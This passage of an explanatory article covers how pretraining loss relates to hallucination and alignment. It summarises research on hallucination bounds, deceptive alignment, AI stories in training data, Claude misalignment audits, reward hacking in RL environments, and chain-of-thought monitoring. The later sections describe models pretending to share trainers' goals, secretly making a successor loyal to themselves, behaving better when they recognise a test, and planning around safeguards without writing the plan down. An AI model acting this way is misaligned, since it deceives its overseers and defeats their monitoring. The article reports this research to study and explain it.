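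Scores can also improve with size and then get worse, as they did on a task that tested whether models would resist instructions hidden in their input. Results from small models therefore don't reliably show even whether larger ones will do better or worse.

Post-training has since reduced how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Invented facts have been harder to eliminate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

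### Why a good predictor invents birthdays

Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will make such errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Its test consists half of statements drawn from the training distribution, all of them valid, and half of errors picked at random. Then

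model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ.

The model's error rate is the chance that a statement it generates is false, and δ is a measure of poor calibration.

The bound follows from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. The missing probability must go to other statements, and most of it must go to errors when valid statements are few compared with errors.

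If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model that has to name a date can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The true date makes up half of the judge's test, so the judge is wrong half the time. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a random guess is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

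The term δ compares how often the model produces statements above the threshold with how often they occur in the training text. If the model produces them 70% of the time and the text contains them 80% of the time, δ is 0.10. Raising the total probability of these statements to 80% would lower the loss by 0.026 per statement, so training tends to remove the gap. A model can avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", but if the text usually gives an answer, this makes δ large, and lowering the loss makes the model less likely to do it.

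The theory also estimates how often a base model will be wrong about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday it mentions only once. A method due to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of new birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays the text never mentions. A well-calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if it has memorized every birthday mentioned once.

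The exact theorem includes a margin for chance. With perfect calibration and 1 million training examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this case is only 7.7%. With 100 million examples, it rises to 18.0%.

Reasoning cannot recover a birthday that is missing from the model's training data, but better models can still avoid other kinds of error. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one.

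The theorem doesn't cover the superstition about mirrors, because it assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything in the distribution of training documents. A model that repeats a myth from those documents isn't hallucinating under that definition.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Saying "I don't know" can make a model a worse predictor. People rarely write about a birthday to say they don't know it, and when a text states one the model has never seen, guessing evenly among 365 dates gives a loss of 5.9. Putting 99% of the probability on "I don't know" and spreading the rest evenly over the dates raises the loss to 10.5.

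Post-training can reward something other than prediction. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never return an invented answer if it returned "I don't know" whenever a question was beyond those two tools. They blame the persistence of invented facts partly on benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give partial credit.

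They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a required confidence of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, with these expected scores:

| Model's chance of being right | Score for answering, ordinary test | Score for answering, with the penalty |
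|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the penalty, a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. To do this, it needs a good estimate of that chance, which pretraining may help provide. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Lower loss could therefore make truthfulness easier to teach, even though the base model still guesses.

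### A predictor or a system with aims of its own

Some researchers worry that a model could mislead people in pursuit of a goal, rather than by mistake. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked whether training for low loss produces a system that only predicts or one with its own aims. A system that wanted power and knew it was in training might predict text well so that training would leave its goal unchanged. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. During training, the system's outputs and loss could be identical to those of a system that only predicts.

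Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive system, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. The usual arguments for expecting deception assume that the intended goal is complicated, like satisfying human preferences. A system might then learn a cruder goal first, or training might favor a system with a simple goal of its own that works out what its trainers want and pretends to want it too. But a system that already has a good model of the world needs little more to aim at predicting the next token, so a deceptive system would have less of an advantage in simplicity.

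The loss also scores each token separately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for making one prediction worse to gain something later. A deceptive system, by contrast, has to pursue future outcomes. Information that it is in training also does little at first to help a model predict web pages.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a weakness in each of these arguments. A predictor also needs some rule for what counts as the text it should predict, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". That rule may be hard to specify, while a power-seeking system could work out what its trainers expect whenever it needed to. People plan for the long term, so a model that predicts them well needs some machinery for long-term planning, which further training might repurpose. Knowledge of its own situation would also eventually help a model predict text about AI companies or by models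 like itself.

Reinforcement learning makes the question harder. It might only change which text a model predicts, for example by making it predict what a very helpful assistant would write. Or it might keep the parts of the predictor that plan and discard the rest, leaving an agent that pursues rewards. Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility plausible but uncertain. To make it more likely, they suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning or penalizing the model for moving too far from the base model's predictions.

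Nobody has measured how simple these goals are inside a real network, so the arguments give reasons for hope or worry but no probabilities. Since researchers can't tell the two kinds of system apart by their loss, Hubinger and colleagues want them to look for signs of deception inside the network.

Even a model that only predicts text could be dangerous. Developers often have a model continue a conversation in the role of an AI assistant. The model then predicts what an AI would do, and the AIs described in its training data may behave badly.

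### Stories about AI in the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such stories affect behavior. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters to predict text, changing only what the text contained about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AIs behaved well in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved badly.

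They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the current model's values. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

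| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the first effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The improvement after filtering is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm.

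All four models had the same objective, so their differences came from what they learned to predict. Such a change could easily go unnoticed in the average loss, as a rare skill can. If training on the added documents lowered the loss on them by 0.5 per token, the average over the whole mixture would fall by only about 0.005. The effect might be undetectable in the loss on held-out computer code.

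The difference persisted after post-training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples was also better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away.

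The model trained on good examples throughout behaved better than the ordinary model but averaged slightly lower on seven capability benchmarks (45% compared with 49%).

These are small models, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting over a long task. The fine-tuning included safety examples, but these mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception by AI. The models also had no reinforcement learning of the kind that leading companies now use. More extensive post-training might reduce the gap.

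### Four Claude models from one generation

Anthropic has published evidence from much stronger models. 机器之心 reports the misalignment scores Kaplan gave for four Claude models post-trained in the same batch. The scores come from automated audits of the models' behavior, and lower is better.

| Model, from smallest to largest base model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
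| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by 16% from Haiku to Fable. The larger GPT-3 models were less truthful, but they were trained only to imitate text, while these Claude models also had post-training that taught them how to behave. Kaplan explains that a stronger base model generalizes better from that training. For example, it may apply what it learned about honesty in one situation to many others.

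Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 3.2 when it thinks a situation is real and 1.5 when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 31% of the tests, its average is 2.67, the same as Fable's. A model that behaved identically but almost never recognized a test would average about 3.2, close to Haiku's score. So recognizing tests could explain the whole difference between Fable and Haiku, though nothing shows that it does.

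A comparison of four models also can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of size or general ability. But the scores are evidence against the idea that a stronger base model will inevitably behave worse after the same post-training.

Kaplan sees more danger in reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach the model to maximize its score instead of doing what its makers want. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments. This is another reason he warns against limiting the pretraining loss alone.

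### Reasoning that models don't write down

OpenAI is more worried that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor. Developers look for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, but OpenAI's models could do more tasks without one as their loss fell. A model that once had to write out a plan to get around a safeguard might eventually be able to form the same plan without writing it down.

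机器之心 mentions that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat harder to read, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. Reinforcement learning could have caused either change, so both are weaker evidence about the effects of lower loss.

Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding but replies that better pretraining also improves the models that monitor for bad behavior. This is a good answer when the behavior leaves traces, such as a deleted log or an odd line of code, because a stronger monitor is more likely to notice them. It is less convincing for reasoning that leaves no trace until the model acts. A model might also recognize a test without saying so in writing, which would make a good score on an alignment audit harder to interpret.
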